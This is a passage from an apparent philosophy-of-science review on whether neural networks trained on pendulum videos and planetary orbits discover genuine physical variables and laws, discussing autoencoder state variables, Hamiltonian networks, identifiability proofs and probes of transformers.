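The comparison is limited because Schelling's model is simple enough for a reader to see which assumption produces which result, and a network isn't. Sullivan acknowledges that networks are complex and lack built-in theoretical assumptions, but argues that they play a similar role in science. She suggests that they don't provide understanding when their idealizations, or simplifying distortions, fail, but she leaves a full account of such failure to future work, so the test is hard to apply to a particular network.

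### Learned models as phenomenological models

Jensen (2025), in *Uncertainties about Link Uncertainty*, responds to Sullivan by comparing learned models instead to phenomenological models, which describe a phenomenon without deriving it from a theory. Termine, Ratti and Facchini, in *Machine Learning and Theory-Ladenness*, base the same comparison on four traits. Phenomenological models such as Balmer's formula start from measurements, and people adjust the models' mathematical form to fit the data without a theoretical reason for each adjustment. These models don't propose an underlying physical structure, and they are useful for prediction but not for explanation.

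Termine and colleagues argue that people can build such models without domain theory, meaning knowledge of the particular science. An engineer who has trained a network to find signs of Alzheimer's disease in brain scans can retrain it to find arthritis in similar scans of knees without learning anything about knees. Traditional models are harder to transfer. Economists have applied equations for the spread of disease to the spread of financial risk, but they first had to assume that the two spread in similar ways.

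This conflicts with Andrews's argument that machine learning can't be free of theory, but part of the conflict arises because Andrews uses "theory" more broadly. Termine and colleagues also accept that some theory gets into a model through its data, since scientists decide what to measure and how to label it. They call this "theory-infection". They agree with most other philosophers that scientists need domain theory to use the finished model.

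The work of Chen and colleagues largely supports this account, since they used the same kind of network for all nine systems. But they got the right number of state variables for the double pendulum only by rounding to an even number, a rule that came from domain theory. Termine and colleagues claim only that a model can predict accurately without domain theory, and finding the right state variables may require more than accurate prediction does.

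If the double pendulum network is a phenomenological model, it isn't surprising that its variables are unreadable, and the model succeeds if it predicts the motion. Physicists would need theory to connect the variables with angles and velocities. The comparison with Balmer's formula is imperfect, though, because the formula involved no claim about the atom's structure. The claim that a system has four state variables is a claim about its structure, and it could be false even if the predictions were good.

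It is also unclear whether such a model leads towards theory. Norelli, Votsis and Williamson (2025) argue in *The Interplay of Data, Models, and Theories in Machine Learning* that people can infer theoretically grounded models from data. Termine and colleagues leave open whether scientists should build more domain theory into their networks.

### Whether "partial understanding" is only a new name

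Critics who think physics needs laws can object that this is just curve fitting under a more flattering name. Freeborn agrees that neural networks are literally sophisticated curve fitters. The conditions for understanding are also easy to meet. Nineteenth-century engineers built machines that predicted tides by adding up the motions of a set of wheels. These machines contained a compact model of the tides, had fixed rules connecting their dials to the sea, and made reliable predictions, but few people would say they understood anything.

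This is a good objection to the word "understanding", but Freeborn's conditions still distinguish some fitted curves from others. The addition network did almost perfectly on its training pairs both before and after it learned the general rule, so the change was visible only in its results on other pairs.

The word "partial" is harder to defend, because it implies that the knowledge can be completed by adding to it. Newton could do this with Kepler's ellipses, but astronomers eventually abandoned Ptolemy's epicycles. The double pendulum's four variables will probably not be abandoned, because if they are correct, physicists can rewrite the known law of motion in terms of them, even if the result is clumsy. Nobody can be as sure about the variables for a flame.

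### A standard that accepted theories also miss

People who think prediction is enough can object that the standard is too high. As Freeborn notes, Newton couldn't fully explain why gravity follows an inverse-square law. If complete understanding requires a derivation from something deeper, Newton's theory of gravity was incomplete too. The usual equations for a double pendulum are also idealized, since they ignore friction. Freeborn concedes that many scientific models, and probably most human understanding, fall short of the ideal. A physicist who catches a ball doesn't solve Newton's equations and couldn't write down what the brain does instead.

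But a standard can be useful even if nothing meets it completely. Newton's theory lacked a deeper derivation, but people could write it down and apply it to everything from cannonballs to planets. The double pendulum network lacks a deeper derivation too, and it also falls short on being written down and applied widely. Freeborn points out that the physicist catching the ball would probably miss it on the Moon, and the network has more in common with that physicist than with Newton's theory.

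## How closely learned variables match angles, velocities and momenta

Learned variables may be correct even if nobody can interpret them. Any smooth, invertible change of variables turns a pendulum's angle and angular velocity into another pair that describes it just as completely, and prediction error alone gives no reason to prefer the textbook pair. A fair comparison therefore has to start with the features that every correct set of variables shares.

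### A pendulum in unfamiliar variables

Suppose someone describes the pendulum with

a = θ + 0.1ω

b = θ − 0.1ω

where θ is in radians, ω is in radians per second and the 0.1 is in seconds. At constant speed, a is where the rod will be in a tenth of a second and b is where it was a tenth of a second ago. The original pair is easy to get back, since θ = (a + b)/2 and ω = 5(a − b). Putting these into the pendulum's two equations gives

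da/dt = 5(a − b) − 2.94 sin((a + b)/2)

db/dt = 5(a − b) + 2.94 sin((a + b)/2)

where 2.94 is a tenth of 29.4 per second squared, the value of g/l for the simulated pendulum of Chen and colleagues. Few physicists would recognise a pendulum in these equations, but they predict exactly the same motion. The description still needs two numbers. If the rod returns to the same angle and velocity after 1.16 seconds, a and b also return to their old values after 1.16 seconds.

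Close to the hanging position, where the sine of a small angle is nearly the angle itself, the equations become

da/dt ≈ 3.53a − 6.47b

db/dt ≈ 6.47a − 3.53b

The four coefficients form the Jacobian, a table showing how strongly each rate of change depends on each variable. For the angle and angular velocity, its entries are 0, 1, −29.4 and 0. The two tables share no entries, but they have the same eigenvalues, which determine whether a small disturbance grows, dies away or oscillates. The eigenvalues of a two-by-two table depend only on the sum of its diagonal entries, which is zero for both tables, and on its determinant. The determinant is 0 × 0 − 1 × (−29.4) = 29.4 for the old table and 3.53 × (−3.53) − (−6.47) × 6.47 = 29.4 for the new one. Both tables therefore have eigenvalues of ±5.42i, so the system oscillates at 5.42 radians per second, or one swing every 1.16 seconds.

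This works for any smooth change of variables. If J is the old Jacobian at an equilibrium and P is the matrix of the change of variables' partial derivatives there, the new Jacobian is PJP⁻¹. This is a similarity transformation, so it preserves eigenvalues. Away from an equilibrium, the curvature of the change of variables adds another term, proportional to the speed of the motion, so eigenvalues are guaranteed to match only at equilibria.

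Distances between states, the shapes of loops and the speeds at which the numbers change all depend on the choice of variables. If a pendulum swings over the top, its angle has to jump from 360 degrees to 0 at some point, so no smooth variable can follow the angle all the way round. The pendulum's states form a cylinder, which two smooth variables can flatten into a ring, with the angle running around it and the velocity running outwards. This is about the best match that any smooth pair can achieve for such a pendulum.

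### Energies and masses

Kinetic and potential energy don't determine a pendulum's state, because they don't depend on the signs of the angle and the velocity. Energy is therefore a weak test of learned variables. A probe could recover it perfectly even if the network had lost both signs.

Video of a freely swinging pendulum can't determine its mass, so a network can at best find a variable proportional to its angular momentum. For a weight on a light rod, angular momentum is ml²ω, but the mass m cancels out of the equation of motion. A lead weight and a wooden one swing alike, apart from the effects of air, and look alike if painted the same colour. With a double pendulum, changing the ratio of the two masses affects the motion, but doubling both masses does not. If a probe outputs energy in joules, the information about mass came from the labels used to train it.

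### Reading angles and velocities out of the variables

Chen and colleagues trained a five-layer network as a probe to estimate known quantities from their neural state variables, using labels for 30 percent of the data. For comparison, they also trained it on the same number of principal components of the longer latent vectors. Principal components are the weighted sums of the vectors' entries that capture the most variation. The average errors were as follows:

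| Quantity | Neural state variables | Components of 8,192 numbers | Components of 64 numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single pendulum, angle | 6.15° | 19.99° | 63.23° |
| Single pendulum, velocity | 43.45°/s | 134.68°/s | 252.00°/s |
| Double pendulum, first angle | 10.32° | 29.23° | 16.87° |
| Double pendulum, second angle | 10.17° | 45.74° | 16.89° |
| Double pendulum, first velocity | 88.01°/s | 163.67°/s | 196.52°/s |
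| Double pendulum, second velocity | 126.88°/s | 380.42°/s | 322.27°/s |

The neural state variables do best in every row, but the baseline is weak. Images of a turning rod form a closed loop, which takes two weighted sums to represent, so two principal components can both be taken up by the angle, with none left for the velocity. A probe with access to all 64 numbers would have been a better comparison, because it could have distinguished information that the second autoencoder lost from information it only scrambled.

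A pendulum released from 90 degrees passes the bottom at about 440 degrees per second, so the probe's error of 43 degrees per second is around a tenth of the top speed. Released from 20 degrees, the pendulum reaches only 108 degrees per second, and the probe's estimate is of little use. The angle error of 6 degrees is also large for the smaller swing. The same team's first network, which has a much longer latent vector, draws the rod within 0.22 degrees of the correct angle on average. Part of this difference probably comes from the jumps that Zhang and colleagues found in the neural state variables, since a function with jumps is hard for a probe to learn.

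A five-layer probe can also undo considerable scrambling, so its success is evidence that the learned variables encode the angle, but not that any one of them behaves like an angle.

### "Alternative physics"

Columbia Engineering announced the work of Chen and colleagues under a headline about roboticists discovering "Alternative Physics". This claim rested on the two double-pendulum variables that nobody could identify, and on the fact that each restart produced different variables. Hod Lipson, who directs the laboratory, wondered whether aliens would have found the same laws of physics as humans. According to the press release, there are other ways to describe the universe, and the ones physicists chose may not be perfect.

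The variables a and b show how easily such a mystery can arise, even with an ordinary pendulum. Over a small swing, each has a correlation of 0.88 with the angle, but their correlations with the velocity are only 0.48 and −0.48. Someone who checked them one at a time would conclude that both loosely match the angle and neither matches the velocity, even though 5(a − b) is exactly the velocity.

The Columbia team tried combinations of known quantities, but no short formula will match a variable that jumps. Zhang and colleagues ran a formula search on the single pendulum's neural state variables and found no combination of elementary functions, angle and angular velocity that captured them. The probes recovered the double pendulum's velocities better from the four learned variables than from the principal components, so the learned variables must contain at least some information about velocity.

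We should also expect different variables after each restart, because training starts from random weights and the prediction error does not favor any one of the many equally complete sets of variables. If each set is complete, an invertible change of variables relates it to the angles and velocities, and the known law of motion can be rewritten in terms of the learned variables. All the sets are then alternative coordinates for the same physics and make the same predictions.

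The more modest claim, that physicists' usual variables may not be the best ones, could still be true. Good coordinates have often made hard problems easy. The evidence for better coordinates would be a simpler law, but the law for a variable that jumps between patches is more complicated than the pendulum equation.

### Smooth neural state variables

*Automated Discovery of Operable Dynamics from Videos* removes most of the jumps by adding two terms to the training loss of the second autoencoder. The smoothness term penalizes any step longer than 0.05 between neighbouring moments, in a space where each variable runs from −1 to 1. A network can shorten its steps most easily by shrinking all the states towards a point, so the space-filling term pushes the states to spread evenly through the space. Without the space-filling term, the single pendulum's states collapsed into a tiny region, and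 enlarging the region afterwards did not give accurate long-term predictions.

With both terms, the fastest change in the single pendulum's variables fell to about a sixth of its earlier value. Some jumps must have remained, because the team discarded the trajectories with the largest steps before fitting the vector field.

The learned vector field is smooth, so the team could compare the eigenvalues of its Jacobian with the known physics without first matching any variable to an angle. They searched for a point where the field is zero and decoded it into a picture, which showed a pendulum hanging straight down. From the Jacobian at that point, they calculated the natural frequencies, which are the frequencies of small oscillations. The table gives them in radians per second, with the average and standard error over three training runs.

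| Oscillation | From the equations | From the learned field |
|---|---|---|
| Mass on a spring | 8.944 | 10.629 ± 1.267 |
| Single pendulum | 5.425 | 5.157 ± 0.290 |
| Double pendulum, fast mode | 14.007 | 16.149 ± 2.299 |
| Double pendulum, slow mode | 6.404 | 6.881 ± 0.871 |

The double pendulum has two modes because its arms can swing together or in opposite directions. The equations of motion printed in the supplement leave out some terms involving the masses and would give frequencies of about 19.1 and 5.6. But the energy formula on the same pages does give 14.0 and 6.4, so the comparison is sound, except that it ignores friction.

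The single pendulum's frequency is about 5 percent too low, and the spring's is 19 percent too high. All four averages are within about one and a third standard errors of the right value, partly because the standard errors are so large. For the spring, a standard error of 1.267 over three runs means that individual runs typically differed from their average by about 2.2, or a fifth of the estimate. The spring should have been the easiest case, since its equation is linear. Timing it with a stopwatch could give a more accurate frequency, because one oscillation takes 0.70 seconds and the videos last a full second. The method is more impressive as a check on the variables than as a way to measure a frequency, because it gets a known physical number, at least roughly, from the slopes of a learned function at a state that may not appear in any video.

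A change of variables also leaves the periods of larger swings unchanged. In the learned space, all the spring's trajectories took the same time to complete a loop, whereas the pendulum's took longer as the swings grew. Both results agree with mechanics. A pendulum released from 90 degrees takes about 18 percent longer per swing than one released near the bottom.

The simulated flow past a cylinder has no angle to match, so such features are the main evidence. In slow flow, the three learned variables settle at a point. In faster flow, they end up circling a closed loop, which corresponds to vortices being shed from alternate sides of the cylinder. The team also found many stable resting points with different energies, probably because the flow speed differed between videos and each speed has its own steady flow. If so, at least one of the three variables records a simulation setting that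 stays fixed as the fluid moves.

The team's test for chaos in the double pendulum is less reliable. They measured how far two trajectories with nearly identical starts drifted apart, and how many small boxes in the learned space each trajectory visited. Both measures depend on the learned variables, so another training run could put the boundary between regular and chaotic motion in a different place. The general pattern is still right, because the motions they classified as chaotic mostly stayed further from the resting state, and a double pendulum becomes chaotic at higher energies.

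### TIDE and its formulas

Zhang and colleagues' TIDE also penalizes abrupt changes, but more severely. It adds up the change from one moment to the next, the change in that change, and so on to the fourth order, with weights of 5, 25, 125 and 625. It first rescales each variable to a fixed range, so that shrinking the space doesn't reduce the penalty. Alongside this, a small network learns to predict the variables' next values, because Zhang and colleagues expect good variables to have simple dynamics.

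For the single pendulum, the variables TIDE learned formed a ring, with the pendulum's angle changing around the ring and its velocity changing from the inside outwards. The variables changed smoothly through each video, and TIDE learned them without labels.

The numerical comparisons need more care. One uses mutual information, which measures how much knowing one quantity narrows down another. TIDE scored 0.68 on the single pendulum, against 0.48 for the original neural state variables. If these are natural logarithms, a score of 0.68 means narrowing the possibilities by a factor of about two, which is not much for variables that are supposed to determine the state. On the double pendulum the scores were 1.39 and 1.35, a difference smaller than the spread between runs. The exact mutual information between two complete sets of variables also stays the same however badly someone scrambles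 either set, so it can't measure smoothness. TIDE's advantage may come from how Zhang and colleagues estimated the scores, because they smoothed the data first, which blurs variables that jump.

They also searched for formulas that give the learned variables in terms of the known ones. For one of the single pendulum's variables they found

z₀ = (0.27 − 0.15 sin(θ + 1.48)) sin(2θ − 0.9) − 0.74 sin θ − 0.26

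On average, the formulas for the single pendulum differ from the learned variables by about 0.08, compared with about 0.58 for the best formulas for the original neural state variables, so the learned variables are easier to interpret. But z₀ alone does not determine the angle, because its formula gives about −0.35 at both 0 and 190 degrees, which are nearly opposite positions. Any smooth function of the angle that returns to its starting value after a full turn must take some values more than once during that turn, so the second variable is needed to tell the two positions apart.

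The formulas for the double pendulum have a more serious gap, because they don't determine both arms' velocities. The first contains only the first arm's angle, the second contains both angles, and the third contains both angles plus a velocity term that never exceeds 0.00021. Only the fourth has a noticeable velocity term, and it depends on the difference between the two velocities. If the formulas were exact, the four variables would be the same at the same angles whether both arms were turning at 100 degrees per second or at 200. Either the learned variables have lost one of the velocities or the formulas have missed it. The second is more likely, since the formulas are also off by about 0.08 on average, which is enough to hide a small velocity term. Even so, the formulas don't establish that TIDE found a complete set of variables.

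Zhang and colleagues say their variables may not perfectly match the ones humans use. A later method, *LyTimeT* (2025), reports higher mutual information and more accurate formulas than TIDE. It uses linear correlation to select its most physically meaningful latent dimensions, which presumably requires knowing the physical quantities already.

### Networks with a built-in momentum

A more direct way to get physical variables is to build part of mechanics into the network. In the form of mechanics that William Hamilton developed in the nineteenth century, a single function H of position q and momentum p, usually the total energy, determines the motion:

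dq/dt = ∂H/∂p

dp/dt = −∂H/∂q

If H doesn't itself depend on time, its value never changes along the motion, because the two contributions to dH/dt cancel.

Greydanus, Dzamba and Yosinski (2019), in *Hamiltonian Neural Networks*, replaced the Hamiltonian H with a neural network and trained it so that its slopes matched the observed rates of change. To apply this to images, they simulated 200 pendulum runs of 100 frames each, with the rod never more than 30 degrees from vertical. They shrank each frame to 28 by 28 grey pixels and fed pairs of frames to an autoencoder with two latent numbers. The predictions of an ordinary network using the same kind of latent numbers soon lost energy, but those of the Hamiltonian network stayed close to the true motion for hundreds of frames.

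The model by Greydanus and colleagues has two latent numbers. The second acts like a momentum, but only because they added a term to the training error that makes it follow the change in the first from one frame to the next. *Hamiltonian Generative Networks* (2019) objects that this treats momentum as velocity, which works for a single pendulum but not in general.

The double pendulum that Chen and colleagues filmed is a good example of why not. With the arm sizes and masses listed for it, the momentum that belongs to the second arm's angle is about

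p₂ = 0.0012 ω₂ + 0.0020 cos(θ₁ − θ₂) ω₁

in kilogram metres squared per second. When the arms are parallel, the first arm's velocity counts for more in the second arm's momentum than the second arm's own velocity does. A network that had to use velocities as momenta would have the wrong variables for Hamilton's equations.

Without the extra term, the Hamiltonian form leaves a lot of freedom in the choice of variables. Bertalan, Dietrich and colleagues (2019), in *On Learning Hamiltonian Systems from Data*, extracted a position, a momentum and an H from pendulum movies. They pointed out that their method can recover the original position and momentum only up to an arbitrary constant scale and a symplectic map, which is a change of variables that keeps Hamilton's equations in the same form. For a system with one position and one momentum, a symplectic map is one that preserves areas, such as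 adding the position to the momentum, or doubling the position while halving the momentum. Once we allow a constant scale, even a and b qualify as a position and a momentum, so a network could satisfy Hamilton's equations perfectly with that pair.

Plots of the latent space can't show whether the learned variables match the physical ones either. *Unifying physical systems' inductive biases in neural ODE using dynamics constraints* (2022) repeated the pixel experiment and got perfect circles in the latent space with both a Hamiltonian network and its own method. The closed loops mean that the motion neither gains nor loses energy, but a and b also trace closed loops.

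The assumption that a quantity is conserved can also be wrong. Greydanus and colleagues trained a network on measurements from a real pendulum, and the network kept its energy-like quantity roughly constant even though friction was reducing the pendulum's actual energy.

Even if a Hamiltonian network's second variable is exactly the rate of change of its first, the first might be the pendulum's angle a tenth of a second from now instead of its present angle. The pendulum's present state determines both its angle and its velocity at that later time. Because the law of motion doesn't change with time, the later pair obeys the same equations as the present pair and has the same energy. An encoder that receives two frames has enough information to compute either pair, and a decoder can undo the time shift when it draws the picture, so the training error might be equally low with either pair.

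### When a match can be proved

This last ambiguity disappears if the encoder receives only one frame at a time. A single frame doesn't contain the velocity, so the encoder's output can depend only on the position. In *Physics from Video*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) use such an encoder and prove that, under certain conditions, its output must be the true position apart from a choice of unit and zero point.

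The proof is short. Suppose that the true position z obeys z″ + γ₁z′ + γ₀z = 0, which describes a small swing with friction, and that the learned number is some smooth function f(z). Training forces the learned number to obey an equation of the same form, with its own coefficients η₁ and η₀. Writing v for the velocity z′, the second derivative of f(z) is f′(z)z″ + f″(z)v². Substituting this into the learned equation, and using the true equation to replace z″, gives

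f″(z)v² + (η₁ − γ₁)f′(z)v + η₀f(z) − γ₀z f′(z) = 0

For a fixed position, this is a quadratic equation in v. A quadratic has at most two solutions unless all its coefficients are zero. So if the videos show the pendulum passing the same position at three different velocities, every coefficient must be zero. That makes f″ zero, so f is a straight line, and η₁ equals γ₁ as long as f isn't constant. The last coefficient then gives η₀ = γ₀.

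The proof's requirements also determine what to film. A pendulum with a little friction passes each position more slowly on each successive swing, so one video a few swings long is enough for the proof. Without friction, the pendulum passes a given position at only two velocities, one in each direction, so the proof requires another video with a swing of a different size.

On real videos of pendulums 0.45, 0.90 and 1.50 metres long, the method estimated lengths of 0.50, 0.97 and 1.60 metres. Repeated estimates agreed closely, so the errors of 7 to 11 percent are systematic. The method overestimated all three lengths. The small-swing equation would cause this if the swings were large, because a large swing takes longer and makes the pendulum seem longer.

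A follow-up, *On Parameters of Nonlinear Scalar Dynamics from Video* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), supports this explanation. It extended the proof to a class of equations that includes the full pendulum equation, with its sine term. On real videos of a pendulum 0.50 metres long, the small-swing equation gave a length of 0.565 metres and the full equation gave 0.515. Finding the length still required a known value for the strength of gravity, because the motion depends only on the ratio of gravity to length.

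The full pendulum equation also fixes the unit of the learned variable. If z obeys the small-swing equation, so does 2z, and a network could learn either. The full equation uses the sine of the angle, which repeats every 360 degrees, so doubling the angle breaks the equation. Wang and colleagues prove that an encoder that fits the full equation exactly must produce the angle itself, except that the sign may be flipped or whole turns added. This is the strongest match between a learned variable and a known one in this work.

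The result depends on choosing the form of the equation in advance. Suppose an encoder learned y = sin θ, the weight's sideways position, in place of the angle. This works just as well for swings of less than 90 degrees, but without friction the equation becomes

y″ = −(g/l) y√(1 − y²) − y(y′)²/(1 − y²)

with an extra term in the square of the velocity. If people allow such terms, the videos can't decide between the angle and the sideways position. Wang and colleagues' remedy is to calculate, from the fitted equation, the change of variables that removes the squared term. Here it is the inverse sine, which gives back the angle. In a simulated test, this reduced the mismatch with the true angle from 5.6 percent to 0.3 percent.

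A learned variable can closely match the true one and still give inaccurate estimates of physical constants. In simulated videos of a cart on a spring, the learned position was accurate to about 1 percent whether the cart moved in one direction or both. But with motion in only one direction, the estimated strength of the drag was typically off by 45 percent, because the effect of drag then can't be distinguished from a slight nonlinearity in the position scale. With two speeds in each direction, the error in the drag estimate fell to about 1.3 percent.

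Learned variables can also represent quantities that stay constant within each video but differ between videos, such as the length of a rod. *Meta-iLaD* (2026) proves that a model can recover these quantities, except for their order, scale and zero point, if the videos cover enough different values. If the model has more variables than it needs for these quantities, the extra ones contain only noise.

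Wang and colleagues' proofs require knowing the form of the law before training, which is nearly the reverse of finding the variables first and the laws later. They also apply only to systems with a single position and its velocity. The argument about three velocities doesn't extend to coupled systems such as the double pendulum, because smooth trajectories there still allow more than one choice of coordinates.

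## Whether an accurate predictor contains a law of motion

A network can have the right state variables and still lack the law that relates them. Planetary orbits are a good test case because physicists know the law and can simulate as many orbits as they need. The networks trained on orbits so far receive coordinates instead of video, so they don't first have to locate the planet in an image.

### Ten million solar systems

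Vafa and colleagues trained a transformer, the kind of network behind language models, with 109 million parameters. It learned from 10 million simulated sequences, each recording a star and up to ten planets at intervals of either a week or six months. The team divided each coordinate axis into 7,000 bins, covering 50 times the Earth's distance from the Sun in each direction. The network read a sequence and predicted the next bin, much as a language model predicts the next word.

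The network's predictions accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation in the true values (R² > 0.9999) for solar systems that were not in its training data. Even 100 steps ahead, the average squared error was about a thousand times smaller than that of a forecast that the planet would not move. Kepler's laws could also predict these orbits well, so the accuracy alone doesn't show whether the network had learned Newton's laws.

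### The inductive bias probe

To find out, Vafa and colleagues looked at how the network generalizes from a few examples. Someone who thinks of an orbit in terms of masses, positions and velocities will tend to treat any new quantity as a function of those. The inductive bias probe tests for this tendency in six steps:

1. The team chooses the state that a Newtonian would use. For one planet moving in a plane, this is six numbers: the two masses, and the planet's position and velocity relative to the star.
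2. They invent a new quantity by adding up the six numbers with random weights, and calculate its value at one random moment in each of 100 sequences.
3. They fine-tune a copy of the transformer on these 100 examples, which means that they continue its training on the new task. The copy then predicts the invented quantity for other orbits.
4. They repeat this with other random weights until they have 100 fine-tuned copies.
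5. For many pairs of moments, they measure how far apart the copies' predictions are.
6. They do the same with an "oracle", a simple model that learns from the same examples but receives the true six numbers as its input.

The network's predictions should be similar at two moments with nearly the same state, because any smooth function of the state has nearly the same value at both. The predictions don't have to be correct, because 100 examples fit many different functions. The fine-tuned copies often made different predictions for orbits in very similar states, and similar predictions for orbits in very different ones.

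Vafa and colleagues say that the probe doesn't depend on how the state is described. This is true of their board-game version, which tries arbitrary functions of the state, but less clearly true of the orbit version, which uses weighted sums of position and velocity. These sums are simple only in Newton's variables. For a star of known mass, the size, shape and orientation of the ellipse, together with the planet's place on it, specify the same state. The sums are complicated in those variables, so a network that used the ellipse variables would learn them more slowly than the oracle. But it should still treat nearly identical states alike, and the transformer often didn't.

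The Othello experiments suggest that such a network might instead have learned only what helps it predict the next step. The team trained networks on lists of Othello moves, then fine-tuned them to reconstruct the board. The reconstructed board was often wrong but allowed the same legal moves as the true one. Training a network to predict the next move rewards it only for information that affects that move.

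### Fitting the force

In a second test, Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned the transformer to predict a real physical quantity, the Sun's pull on each of the eight planets. They trained it on the true force at 1 percent of the recorded moments, and its predictions for the remaining moments were poor. An oracle that averaged the forces at the two labelled moments with the most similar states did well.

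The team then fine-tuned the transformer to predict the strength of the force in thousands of simulated systems, and used symbolic regression to find a formula for its predictions in terms of the masses m₁ and m₂ and the distance r. They repeated the search on five samples of 1,000 predictions.

| Sample | Formula for the force, up to a constant factor |
|---|---|
| True law | m₁m₂/r² |
| 1 | [sin(1/sin(r − 0.24)) + 1.45] / (1/r + m₂) |
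| 2 | cos(cos(2.19m₁)) |
| 3 | cos(sin(0.48/m₁)) |
| 4 | sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁) |
| 5 | cos(cos(e^m₂)) |

Three of the five formulas don't contain the distance. Given the oracle's predictions, the same search found the true law all five times.

Vafa and colleagues conclude that the transformer behaves as if it constructed a different law for each sample. But the samples were drawn at random from the predictions of one fine-tuned network, so the same function produced them all. More likely, the predictions followed no short formula, and each search returned whatever happened to fit its sample slightly better than the alternatives. The transformer still failed, since the search worked when the predictions were good.

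The oracle also had an unfair advantage, because it received the planet's mass. The force is proportional to that mass, but the planet's orbit barely depends on it, so the transformer could hardly infer the mass from the coordinates. It did receive the true force at two moments in each test system, and could in principle have learned the missing factor from those. The team partly answered this objection by training another transformer on pairs of bodies with similar masses, whose motions around their common centre depend on both masses. The formula was then m₁/e^r, which at least decreases with distance but is still wrong. The planet's mass also can't explain the failure in the first test, because the team had rescaled the forces there so that the largest in each orbit was 1.

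### Whether fine-tuning erased the physics

Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Observer Effect in World Models* that the test itself caused the poor result. Fine-tuning changes a network's weights, so a poor result afterwards may reveal little about what the network had learned before. They repeated the orbit experiment but left the trained transformer unchanged and fitted a linear probe, which can only take a weighted sum of the network's internal numbers. On 50 sets of orbits unlike those in the training data, the probe's estimates of the force had a correlation of 0.91 with the true values. The correlation was 0.05 for the fully fine-tuned network and 0.65 for one in which they had retrained only the last layer.

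They also found that, after fine-tuning, the planet's speed and its distance from the star were harder to read from the network, but the mass was not. They attribute this to the fine-tuning data, in which every star had the same mass, whereas stellar masses in the original training data varied widely.

The evidence that the unaltered network contained Newton's law is weaker. The probe's estimates of the force were off by about 25 percent on average, which is a lot for a network that predicts orbits so precisely. A symbolic regression on these estimates gave 1/r² plus an extra term that depended on the distance and the star's mass. This formula resembles Newton's law but is not equivalent to it, because in Newton's law the masses multiply 1/r² and nothing is added.

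Both findings can be right. Internò and colleagues show that the transformer contained information about force, and that the fine-tuning removed much of it. Vafa and colleagues show that the transformer didn't use this information when learning something new. If it had already represented force as a distinct quantity, small changes should have been enough to make it output force.

### Bins, noise and memory

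Liu and colleagues looked for the cause in the transformer's design and found three features that mattered, the first being the bins. Each bin is represented by a list of numbers that starts out random, so neighbouring bins are initially no more alike than bins at opposite ends of the axis. The network has to learn from the data which bins are next to each other. In the trained network that Vafa and colleagues released, a linear probe recovered a bin's coordinate from its list of numbers with an R² of only 0.86.

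The problem was that there were too many fine bins. In experiments on simple waves, Liu and colleagues found that the shortfall in R² followed a rule:

1 − R² ≈ 0.52 × (number of bins)^1.33 / (amount of training data)^1.15

Using ten times as many bins therefore makes the shortfall about 21 times as large, and compensating for it takes about 14 times as much data. But using very few bins makes the predictions imprecise, because each bin is wide.

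Over an axis this long, an R² of 0.86 still leaves a typical error of about 11 times the Earth's distance from the Sun, or twice Jupiter's. A network that encoded the planets' positions no more precisely than this could not have predicted their orbits so accurately. It must have encoded them in some form that this probe missed, perhaps in later layers. A poor result from a linear probe is therefore weak evidence that the information is absent.

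The network can also take coordinates as ordinary numbers instead of bins. Vafa and colleagues had tried this and found that bins worked better. Liu and colleagues attribute that result to errors that grow during a rollout, which in their own tests often sent the planet into the star or off to infinity. They added random noise to the input positions during training but kept the correct next position as the target, so the network learned to recover from small mistakes. With a suitable amount of noise, the network predicted better without bins than with them, whatever the amount of training data.

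Accurate coordinates and stable rollouts were not enough to make the network Newtonian, which depended on how many past positions it received. When it received only the two most recent positions, a linear probe recovered the strength and components of the force with an R² of about 0.999, while the R² for the lengths of the ellipse's two axes and its orientation was about 0.9. With 100 positions, the R² was about 0.9 for the force and about 0.998 for the ellipse.

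### Why the ellipse predicts better

The network with 100 positions also made more accurate long predictions, so the less Newtonian network was the better predictor. Liu and colleagues explain that fitting an ellipse to many points is less sensitive to noise. Errors in 100 positions largely average out. In their units, a typical orbit has a radius of about 1 and the positions are 0.2 time units apart. With only two positions, an error of 0.001 in one of them changes the estimated velocity by 0.005. After 50 steps, or 10 time units, that velocity error alone could put the predicted position off by about 0.05.

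The data also favoured the ellipse, because every orbit was exactly elliptical. Liu and colleagues simulated a single planet around a fixed star, and Vafa and colleagues calculated each planet's path from Kepler's equation, ignoring the pull of the other planets. The orbits therefore had none of the small departures from an ellipse that Newton's law explains and Kepler's rules do not.

The bins used by Vafa and colleagues made a Newtonian calculation harder still. In one week, the Sun's pull shifts the Earth from where it would have been at constant velocity by about 0.007 of its distance from the Sun. A bin is about twice as wide as that shift, at 0.0143. At Jupiter's distance, the shift is 27 times smaller. Two or three successive weekly positions therefore contain almost no information about the force on an outer planet, and a network can predict such an orbit well only by using a long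 record.

The network with 100 positions does have a law of motion. Given the star's mass, one can convert a position and a velocity into an ellipse and a place on it, and back again. This is a change of variables, and the rule of motion is simple in the new variables. The ellipse stays the same, and the planet sweeps out equal areas in equal times. The network's rule is limited to one planet and one star. In *Transformers don't learn Newton's laws?*, a blog post about the work, Liu notes that the geometric approach works for planetary motion but fails for chaotic systems, and suggests training on more varied tasks.

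If prediction is the goal of science, as Qin thinks, the network with 100 positions is the better model of these orbits. A critic who wants one law for many phenomena will prefer the other network, although its advantage doesn't show up in predictions of single ellipses.

### A force that comes for free

The evidence that the network with two positions is Newtonian is that a probe can read the force from it. But any accurate predictor may make the force readable, because for short time steps

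force on a unit mass ≈ (next position − 2 × current position + previous position) / Δt²

and this holds separately for the horizontal and vertical components. It is a weighted sum of three positions, which is exactly the kind of function that a linear probe can compute. A network that receives the last two positions and predicts the next one has all three available. If they are all present in the same layer, the probe can combine them even though the network never does.

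For example, suppose a planet follows a circular orbit of radius 1 around a star that pulls it with a force of 1. Its horizontal position is 1 now and 0.980067 one step earlier and one step later. The formula gives (0.980067 − 2 + 0.980067)/0.04, or about −0.997, and the true value is −1. The probe would get the force almost exactly right even if the network contained no inverse-square law.

This could also explain why the force was harder to read from the network with 100 positions. That network can locate the planet on its ellipse without keeping the previous position, so the probe may have only two of the three positions it needs.

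Estimating the force as a weighted sum of three positions can't fully explain an R² of 0.999, because some orbits in Liu and colleagues' data pass very close to the star. On the tightest, most elongated orbit, the force at the closest point is 100, but the weighted sum gives only about 19, because the planet swings most of the way around the star in two time steps. The strength of the force is also not a weighted sum of positions, even when its components are. The network must therefore have contained something more than three positions.

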